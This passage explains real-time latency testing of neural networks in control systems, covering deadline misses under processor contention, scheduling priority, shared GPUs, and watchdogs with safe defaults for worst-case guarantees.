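Even that calculation assumes that decisions are independent and that conditions stay the same. When Chen and colleagues ran four other busy programs on the same processor core as one network, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Testing on an idle computer would not have revealed this, even with a million measurements. When they gave the network real-time priority over those programs, it missed none, and its slowest response was 343 µs.

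Testing a network at a higher rate than it normally runs can also understate its decision time. One network took 89 µs per decision when it ran 1,000 times a second but 228 µs at its normal rate of 400, because the processor slowed down under the lighter load. When all the models shared a graphics processor, they missed 39,321 deadlines in total. Merging them into combined programs removed every miss, but the smallest model then took 823 µs instead of 61. That was within the test's 1 ms cycle but more than four times the 0.2 ms available for predicting edge-localized modes.

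Measured percentiles can therefore support a claim about typical operation under the tested load. A worst-case claim also needs a calculated upper limit or a mechanism that enforces one, such as a watchdog that stops waiting and triggers a safe default. The percentiles are still useful with a watchdog because they show how often the default will occur. If a model makes ten decisions a second and one in a million exceeds the limit, the watchdog steps in about every 28 hours. A conveyor could pass or reject one part by default without much harm, but shutting down that often would be impractical for most refineries.
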